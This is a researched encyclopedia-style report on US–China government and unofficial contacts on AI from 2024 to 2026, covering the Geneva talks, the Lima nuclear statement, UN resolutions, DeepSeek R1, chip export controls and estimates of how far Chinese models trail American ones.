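# US–China contacts on AI under the second Trump administration, 2025–2026

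## AI agreements between the two governments before 2025

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their governments first held official talks on AI in 2024. Those talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. His administration set out to win what it called a race, and AI chips became a bargaining point in trade negotiations. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to resume talks through a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

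Trump inherited very few agreements with China on AI. Biden administration officials had held one formal meeting on AI with Chinese officials, in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government had also backed the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. The two had no treaty on AI and no direct line for warning each other of an AI accident. American restrictions on what China could buy were much more firmly established than any of these arrangements.

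### Models, chips and licences

An AI model is a program that a developer trains by having a computer adjust a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program handles text, images or other data well. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights of its main models on its own servers, so customers can use the models but cannot download them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model this way in December 2024.

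Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company might put several hundred thousand questions to a rival's chatbot, collect the answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them. The new model gains some of the rival model's ability, even though the company never obtains the rival's weights. Developers routinely distil their own models, but disputes arise when someone distils a competitor's model without permission.

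AI chips are processors designed for the huge number of simultaneous calculations needed to train and run a model. The two most relevant to this report are the H20 and the H200, both made by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, though neither is Nvidia's best chip.

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before selling a listed product to a given country. If a chip is on the list for China, Nvidia has to apply to the US Commerce Department before shipping it there, and the department can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States restricts high-end chips and the machines that make them so that nobody can use them against it or its allies. He said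 the restrictions affect a very small fraction of trade with China, and he called the policy "small yard, high fence". Xi used the same phrase to Biden that day, describing the policy as conduct unworthy of a major country. The dispute over export controls accompanied nearly every conversation the two governments had about AI.

### The Geneva meeting

US–China government talks on AI originated in a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two leaders affirmed the need for such talks to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that they agreed to set up the talks, in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think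 tank, called the result modest and noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not agree to hold them until they met in Beijing in April 2024, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side, with support from Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the ministry's readout, lists the other bodies in his delegation: the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet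 regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither government's list includes a defence ministry, so any discussion of military AI apparently took place without the officials responsible for it.

Each side used the meeting to raise complaints about the other. The United States raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. The Chinese delegation objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on China's AI industry. It also asked for the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI, which Keaten and Chan read as a move that could sideline the United States. Both governments agreed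 that AI brings opportunities and risks, and that they would keep to what their presidents had agreed at Woodside.

No joint text followed. American officials who briefed reporters beforehand, quoted in Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024), said they were not seeking a joint statement. They ruled out technical collaboration and any negotiation over "technology protection policies", meaning the export controls. They wanted to hear how the other side saw the risks and to open a channel of communication. That was a coherent aim for a first meeting between rivals, but it excluded the Chinese delegation's main grievance. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that nobody can fully separate talks about AI from the rest of the relationship.

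### The Lima statement

The "Lima statement" is a sentence that the US and Chinese governments published separately after Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Nobody signed it, and it contains only one commitment. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

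The Lima statement was still a change. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match US declarations that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and before the Geneva talks US officials would not even confirm that the subject was a priority. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made the statement before. When one asked whether Beijing had shifted its position, he replied that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one, and left them to draw their own conclusions.

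The sentence, however, covers only the decision to *use* a nuclear weapon, not the steps that lead up to it. If software analyzed radar and satellite data, reported incoming missiles and ranked the possible responses, and a president then had a few minutes to choose, the commitment would still be met because a human made the decision. The leaders did not define human control, provide a way to check on it or set a date for discussing it further. The sentence does not mention AI; the contrast with a machine comes from the surrounding paragraph and from Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which includes the words "instead of AI". All other military uses of AI are covered only by a separate sentence, in which the leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks and develop the technology prudently and responsibly, and a breach of that would be hard to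 detect.

Sullivan saw no imminent danger of anyone giving an AI control of nuclear weapons. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing in either field, and he thought a basic principle was a reasonable place to start. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he said, "No, obviously not," and he would not predict further steps.

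### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI, one drafted by the United States and the other by China.

The American text is the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law, and encourages them to test systems for risks before deployment. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). China was not listed as a sponsor on the 11 March draft, but it was one of the 123 sponsors by the time of adoption.

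China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed on 1 July, when the UN General Assembly adopted it with American support. It addresses the gap between rich and poor countries and asks richer states to share knowledge, training and, on mutually agreed terms, technology. It also supports a central role for the UN in international development cooperation and calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Speaking to reporters that day, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role, then criticised a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips, saying that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment (ABC News, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*). The United States had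 therefore backed a text that China could quote against American restrictions, although neither resolution is legally binding.

Both resolutions exclude military AI. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, hoped the negotiations would serve as a model for talks on military uses. The resolutions show that the two governments could agree on general language about civilian AI in a multilateral forum, but they did not create a bilateral mechanism.

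### Joint texts, parallel texts and readouts

Most of what outsiders know about these contacts comes from documents that one government or the other wrote alone, and how reliable a claim is depends heavily on the kind of document it comes from.

When Trump's second term began, the United States and China had no joint text of their own on AI, meaning a single document whose wording both governments had accepted. A joint text can be a legally binding treaty, but more often it is a political declaration. A government can break a declaration without legal consequences, though it cannot plausibly deny having agreed to the wording.

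Parallel texts are separate documents in which the two governments publish the same point in matching words, as they did after the Lima meeting. Diplomats have usually settled the wording in advance. Where the wording matches, readers can fairly treat the point as agreed. Each government has then committed itself in public, but keeps some freedom over what to emphasize or leave out.

An ordinary readout is one government's description of a conversation, so it commits only that government, and not very firmly. *Readouts of Wang Yi* (Zichen, 2024) compares the Chinese and American accounts of the meeting between Sullivan and Wang Yi in August 2024. According to the Chinese readout, the two men agreed to hold a second round of the AI talks "at an appropriate time". According to the American one, which doesn't mention a second round, they discussed next steps on AI safety and risk. Either the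 Americans had agreed and chose not to publicize it, or the Chinese account made a vague exchange sound firmer than it was. It is impossible to tell which from the readouts. No second round took place under Biden.

An official's remark to the press commits a government least, especially when the official is anonymous, as the people who briefed reporters before Geneva were. Colleagues can correct it the next day. But remarks are often the most informative source, because officials use them to explain what they would never put in a readout. For example, Sullivan's answers in Lima show the limits of the sentence on nuclear weapons more clearly than its text does.

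China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted two accounts of the Lima meeting less than four hours apart. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but omits the one on prudent military AI and the leaders' words about addressing AI risks and improving safety. The second, a spokesperson's longer account titled *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes all of these under the heading of common understandings. The omissions from the first account therefore don't show that Beijing refused to endorse these points.

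### The main officials in 2025 and 2026

Trump and Xi make the biggest decisions themselves. Below them, economic officials matter more than they did in Geneva, where diplomats and security staff ran the meeting. In the trade talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side, which includes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that all three men attended economic and trade talks in New York in September 2026, where the teams also discussed AI. By November Bessent was speaking publicly for the new Dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported his view that the two countries would keep competing in AI but had to work together to reduce its risks.

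Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and works on the administration's AI strategy. The Commerce Department decides on chip licences and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Wang Yi is China's foreign minister and a member of the Communist Party's Politburo. He also directs the party's central foreign affairs office, one of the bodies that sent officials to Geneva.

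## The official AI channel in 2025

The Trump administration revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025. It let the Geneva talks lapse, apparently without announcing that they were over. No Trump official appears to have affirmed or disowned the Lima statement that year. The two UN resolutions stood, since neither was binding.

### New orders and a renamed institute

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, which the next president can revoke. Within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government their safety test results. Three days later he signed a replacement, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls for AI systems "free from ideological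 bias or engineered social agendas". Revoking Biden's order did not by itself undo what agencies had already done under it. The new order therefore directed Trump's advisers to identify any such actions that might obstruct his policy, as the National Law Review explained in *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*.

The order assigned that review to the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser, according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The national security adviser's staff had helped lead the American side in Geneva under Biden, and the same office was now helping decide which of Biden's AI measures hindered innovation. The Geneva talks were based on what Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, about two weeks after Biden signed his AI order, and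 did not depend on that order.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", as quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive. CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's measurement agency, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), it would still evaluate safety and look for vulnerabilities, but with more attention to AI's commercial potential. Lutnick also wanted it to look for threats in foreign systems, and it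 later tested Chinese models.

The United States still had technical staff who could have compared testing methods with Chinese experts, but they do not seem to have done so. The Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, found that American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. CAISI also had no obvious counterpart in China. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, is a network of existing bodies that does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

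### The Geneva talks

The two governments held no second AI meeting in 2025. In July 2026, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described talks then planned for September as the first official AI dialogue under Trump. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls the gap in talks a "two year freeze".

Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) describes the second round of talks as "originally scheduled". That probably overstates how firm the plan was, since only the Chinese readout of August 2024 had mentioned a second round, and it gave no date. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he had urged Trump's team during the transition to continue the talks, but that the new administration was "far more laissez-faire"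 and did not seem particularly interested. In April 2025 the administration had still not indicated whether the talks would continue, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

By then most of the people and posts behind the talks were gone. The Asia Society reports that the State Department envoy's post, which Center had held at the time of the Geneva talks, no longer existed after the transition. It argues that the channel disappeared mainly because diplomats and security staff ran it, rather than an institution with both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. This is partly convincing, since a new president replaces much of the White House staff and no permanent agency was responsible for the talks. But a president who wants such an office can easily recreate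 it, so the staffing explains how the channel could end quietly better than it explains why nobody revived it.

Chinese officials apparently did not say in public in 2025 whether they considered the channel open. The closest they came was to describe China's AI diplomacy without mentioning it. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025) records Guo summarizing the results of a large AI conference in Shanghai, including an action plan for global governance and a proposed world AI organization. He did not bring up talks with the United States, and no reporter asked about them. Reporters did ask shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A spokesperson answered that the two sides were in communication about the visit and that there was nothing specific to release. Fudan University's scholars took this to mean that diplomats were pushing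 AI forward, but a standard reply is weak evidence for that.

On 20 May 2025 Beijing hosted British officials for a government dialogue on AI, described in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, co-chaired it, and the Chinese side included four of the agencies that had gone to Geneva. China was evidently willing to hold this kind of meeting in 2025 and had the officials to do it. This suggests that the obstacle to a second round of US–China talks was Washington or the relationship between the two countries, though it does not show that Beijing was pressing for one.

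### The Lima statement

The Lima statement had no expiry date, so it didn't lapse as the talks did. Both governments also continued to endorse its principle in separate declarations, which the Arms Control Association lists in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. China wrote in its November 2025 arms control white paper that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons systems must stay under human control. Congress had made it US policy, in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

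The list contains nothing from the Trump administration until May 2026. That month, the administration wrote in a report to a conference reviewing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This is broader than the Lima statement in one respect, because it covers informing the president as well as the decision itself. But it is a statement of American policy, not a promise to China. The same month, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two leaders could reaffirm the 2024 commitment.

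In Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*, David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI and crypto until March 2026, cited the Lima statement as a past success in talks with China. Fox Business described the statement as an agreement to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems, a common paraphrase that overstates what Biden and Xi approved.

### Unofficial dialogues

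Scholars, former officials and company executives from the two countries kept meeting throughout this period. In these meetings, which diplomats call Track 2, participants may know their governments' thinking but cannot make commitments on their behalf.

The longest-running series of talks on AI and national security began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, with another due in Munich the next month, according to Brookings (2025). Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, counted 14 by June 2026. The two institutions therefore held three rounds while their governments held none. They also published a glossary that sets American and Chinese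 definitions of AI terms side by side, and updated it in January 2026. Private foundations paid for the series, so neither government could end it by cutting a budget, as the China Focus prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* points out.

A second group met by video on 28 February 2025 to discuss risks in AI governance. CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) names Wang Chao, president of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), as head of the Chinese side. His delegation included former ambassador to Washington Cui Tiankai and a senior vice president of the technology company Baidu. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, led the American side. The only published result was that both sides thought AI governance was important and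 wanted to keep talking.

Participants at a meeting in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025 made a long list of recommendations, published in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). They asked the two governments to start talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on testing methods that each side could use alongside the other's. They also wanted an agreement that neither country would launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers, and a separate dialogue among leading laboratories on "loss of control", meaning an AI system that its operators can no longer direct or stop. They noted that vocabulary is part of the difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, whereas Americans who speak of AI security are thinking of dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and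 loss of control.

Other meetings were narrower or more public:

- In July 2025 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series for scientists from several countries, met in Shanghai to discuss AI systems that deceive people. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of computing's Turing Award, took part, according to China Focus.
- On 17 November a forum in Hong Kong included Charlene Barshefsky, a former US trade representative, and Kai-Fu Lee, head of the Chinese company 01.AI. China's ambassador to Washington spoke by video, as CUSEF's *Hong Kong Forum* records.
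- On 5 December experts from both countries met in Vienna to discuss AI and nuclear energy. The organizers published a chair's summary, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026).

The October participants said Track 2 was often "the only functioning venue" for substantive exchange. They had an interest in thinking so, but on AI risk they were close to right. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) argues that such meetings let people try out ideas before their governments have settled positions. The meetings also preserve working relationships for later. They could not replace a government channel in an emergency. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital network, a professor in Beijing could pass on a message from a professor in Washington, but Chinese officials would have no reason to treat it as coming from the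 US government.

These meetings were probably also less able to influence policy in Washington than in Beijing. The Asia Society notes that China's Foreign Ministry relies heavily on outside experts. One of them, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and was in the February video meeting. Colin Kahl, whom Biden had appointed to a senior Pentagon post, led the American side of the Brookings series. Summers had served under Clinton and Obama. Both are well qualified, but neither had an obvious channel to the Trump White House. China Focus adds that no mechanism feeds the glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, the agency that houses CAISI.

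### Why the talks lapsed

No Trump official seems to have given a public reason in 2025, so any explanation rests on indirect evidence.

The Geneva meeting had disappointed people. Four of those who attended told the Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) blames a mismatch between the American delegates, who were technical experts, and the Chinese delegates, who were foreign policy specialists and wanted the controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also traces the failure to the make-up of the delegations. The Asia Society, however, thinks the meeting sorely lacked technical expertise altogether. The poor first meeting made the talks easy to drop,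 but it was a weak reason to drop them, since Sullivan, who knew how badly it had gone, still advised his successors to continue, and they were free to send a different delegation.

The tariff conflict is a more plausible obstacle, though it did not stop officials from meeting. During 2025 Washington raised tariffs and blacklisted more Chinese companies, and Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The participants in the October dialogue blamed the political climate in both countries for the lack of regular official contact. But the conflict also gave officials a reason to meet, and they were holding trade talks in Sweden on the day of Guo's July briefing. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan on 30 October, and more than six months passed before they agreed to hold AI talks. Trade may well have kept AI risk off the agenda, but both governments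 could have raised it at the meetings they were already holding.

AI was a priority for the administration from the first week of Trump's second term, but the goal was faster development. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Times that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

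The administration's distrust of AI safety as a subject fits the same outlook. Lutnick's attack on regulation and the removal of "safety" from the institute's name are good evidence of that distrust, but they mostly concern rules for American companies. CAISI kept testing models for dangerous weaknesses, so the administration had not rejected the idea that AI could be dangerous. It could have discussed those dangers with China without accepting new regulation at home.

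The timing of the change in 2026 suggests that the talks lapsed in 2025 mainly because the administration saw little risk worth discussing with its chief rival. According to the Times, officials began exploring an emergency channel after the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model that industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. By then the trade truce was several months old and Geneva's reputation had not improved, but officials saw more danger in the technology. Sullivan thought something similar had held back the Chinese, whose leaders accepted the need for talks in 2024 but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

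## DeepSeek and American views of Chinese AI

DeepSeek, a small subsidiary of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, contributed a good deal to Washington's sense of being in a race with China. It published its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, the week Trump returned to office. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, on difficult mathematics and programming problems, and DeepSeek released it for free. American technology shares fell sharply. Americans drew contradictory lessons about export controls and were still arguing over them in late 2026.

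### How R1 worked

V3 is a general-purpose language model with 671 billion parameters. Only 37 billion of them are active for each token (a word or piece of a word), which keeps computing costs down. R1 is V3 with extra training in reasoning, described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek's researchers gave the model mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the program scored each one for a correct answer and the required format. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring format, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25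 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its value is +3.9, because a correct answer counts for more when fewer attempts succeed.

Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its answers grew longer during training and it began to check and revise its own work. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This early version's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers added example conversations and further rounds of training. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the competition, against 79.2% for o1. It trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and by much more on a test of factual knowledge (30.1% to 47.0%).

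Fortune (2026) reports that the AI industry had been convinced nobody could challenge American language models. Private investment in American AI was twelve times China's, and Chinese developers were short of chips. DeepSeek nevertheless came close to the best American product. It also published its model's weights and an account of its method, so other developers could build on its work.

### The $5.6 million figure

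Much of the shock came from a report that DeepSeek had trained its model for about $6 million. The figure is for V3, not R1, and comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company later published an estimate for R1 using the same method.

| Training stage | Hours on Nvidia H800 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
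|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: early version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: finished model | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The chip hours reported for V3 are plausible, since DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could complete them in about 57 days. But the company said explicitly that the total excluded earlier research and trial runs with different designs, algorithms and data. The cost estimate covers only chip rental, so it also omits salaries and the cost of building a cluster. The $294,000 figure for R1 excludes the cost of training V3, the model on which R1 was built. Adding the two figures gives about $5.9 million for the final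 training of both models.

The number is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final run if someone already knew exactly what to do. It was a poor figure to compare with the total budgets of OpenAI or Google, though many people did so.

### Reactions in January 2025

Markets reacted on 27 January. The Economist's *China is having another AI moment* (2026) puts the losses at $1 trillion across American capital markets. Nvidia briefly lost 17% of its value, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1% in a day. Investors worried about how good Chinese AI was, and also that it was free, because American laboratories make their money by selling access to their models.

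Trump told Republican members of Congress that day that DeepSeek should be a wake-up call for American industry, though he also saw an advantage in cheaper AI. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called for stronger export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI called R1 impressive and promised better models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that R1 made export controls more important.

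### What R1 showed about export controls

Some argued that the chip controls had failed, or had even backfired by pushing Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips. Others argued that the controls were working and needed tightening, because DeepSeek had built one efficient model but would struggle to get enough chips for later ones.

R1 was weak evidence for either. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the controls, and Washington later banned its sale to China too. DeepSeek's success therefore reflected the looser early rules more than those in force when R1 came out. The Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the real purpose of the controls is to limit the enormous computing power that more advanced AI will need. By that standard, a cheap model in 2025 could not show whether the controls were working.

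Later evidence that the controls backfired mostly concerns Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that DeepSeek still handled most of its traffic on Western hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that in early December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips* (2026), the software already handles large-scale traffic. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that such changes could eventually move the centre of AI development from the United States to China.

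There is less evidence that Chinese chips can train models, which is much harder than running them. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, which means refining it after it had learned most of what it knows, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chips still struggle with training generally. The food-delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model from scratch on domestic chips. China AI Dispatch, a newsletter, took this as a sign that China no longer needed to import the capability that export controls were meant to deny it. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s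 AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of Meituan's claim, which involved 50,000 chips, as a question still to be examined.

DeepSeek apparently also intends to rely on domestic chips for future training. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, relays a report of this plan but gives no details of it. According to the same report, the company is training a 2-trillion-parameter model and plans one with 8 trillion.

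The case that the controls work is based on how much computing power Chinese companies can get. SemiAnalysis found that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Shan and Patel wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (October 2026) that DeepSeek still could not buy the computing power it needed, though they expected it to depend mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. Multiplying the two differences, Somala and Bye of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

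The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, uses the shortage to argue against selling H200s to China. It estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure and is probably too pessimistic about Huawei, but the shortage is large by either estimate.

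Chinese companies have also found ways around US export controls. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) cites a Chinese press report that big technology firms are increasingly buying Nvidia's restricted B300 chips directly instead of through middlemen. This is a setback for enforcement, but it also suggests that Huawei's chips are not good enough or too scarce.

On balance, the export controls have limited China's computing power without stopping its laboratories from making good models. Whether to tighten them is harder to judge, because the shortage of computing power also gives DeepSeek a reason to help Huawei improve. Nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have advanced if Nvidia had been free to sell to China.

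### Competing with open-weight models

Other Americans thought the chip debate overlooked R1's distinctive feature, that anyone could download it. Developers tend to build on good models that are free, and if those models are Chinese, the habits and standards that develop around them will be Chinese too. Their remedy was for American companies to release strong open-weight models. The US government adopted this idea as policy, and DW quotes a government text calling for open models "founded on American values". The drawback is that Chinese laboratories could also download those models.

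Events since then have supported the diagnosis more than they have shown that the remedy works. In July 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. In June 2026 Axios reported that Microsoft was considering offering a version of DeepSeek in one of its office tools.

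Price is part of DeepSeek's appeal, although some comparisons exaggerate its advantage. Bloomberg's *Why China’s Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $14 per million tokens of output, 33 times as much as DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp. That compares a top American model with a much weaker one. CAISI compared DeepSeek's later V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

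### How far Chinese models trail

In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but they did not. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

CAISI reached a similar figure when it tested V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. It found the model about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores and included some non-public ones, which are harder for developers to train towards. V4 Pro scored 800 points on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving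 a task, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Estimates in percentages make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's figure of 2.7% in April 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, and called that a record low, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a record low of around 3%. These figures clearly aren't on the same scale. A percentage gap also depends heavily on how hard the test is. V4 Pro scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one mathematics test, but 46% to 79% on a set of abstract puzzles. Lags in months are the better guide, though they also vary with the choice of tests.

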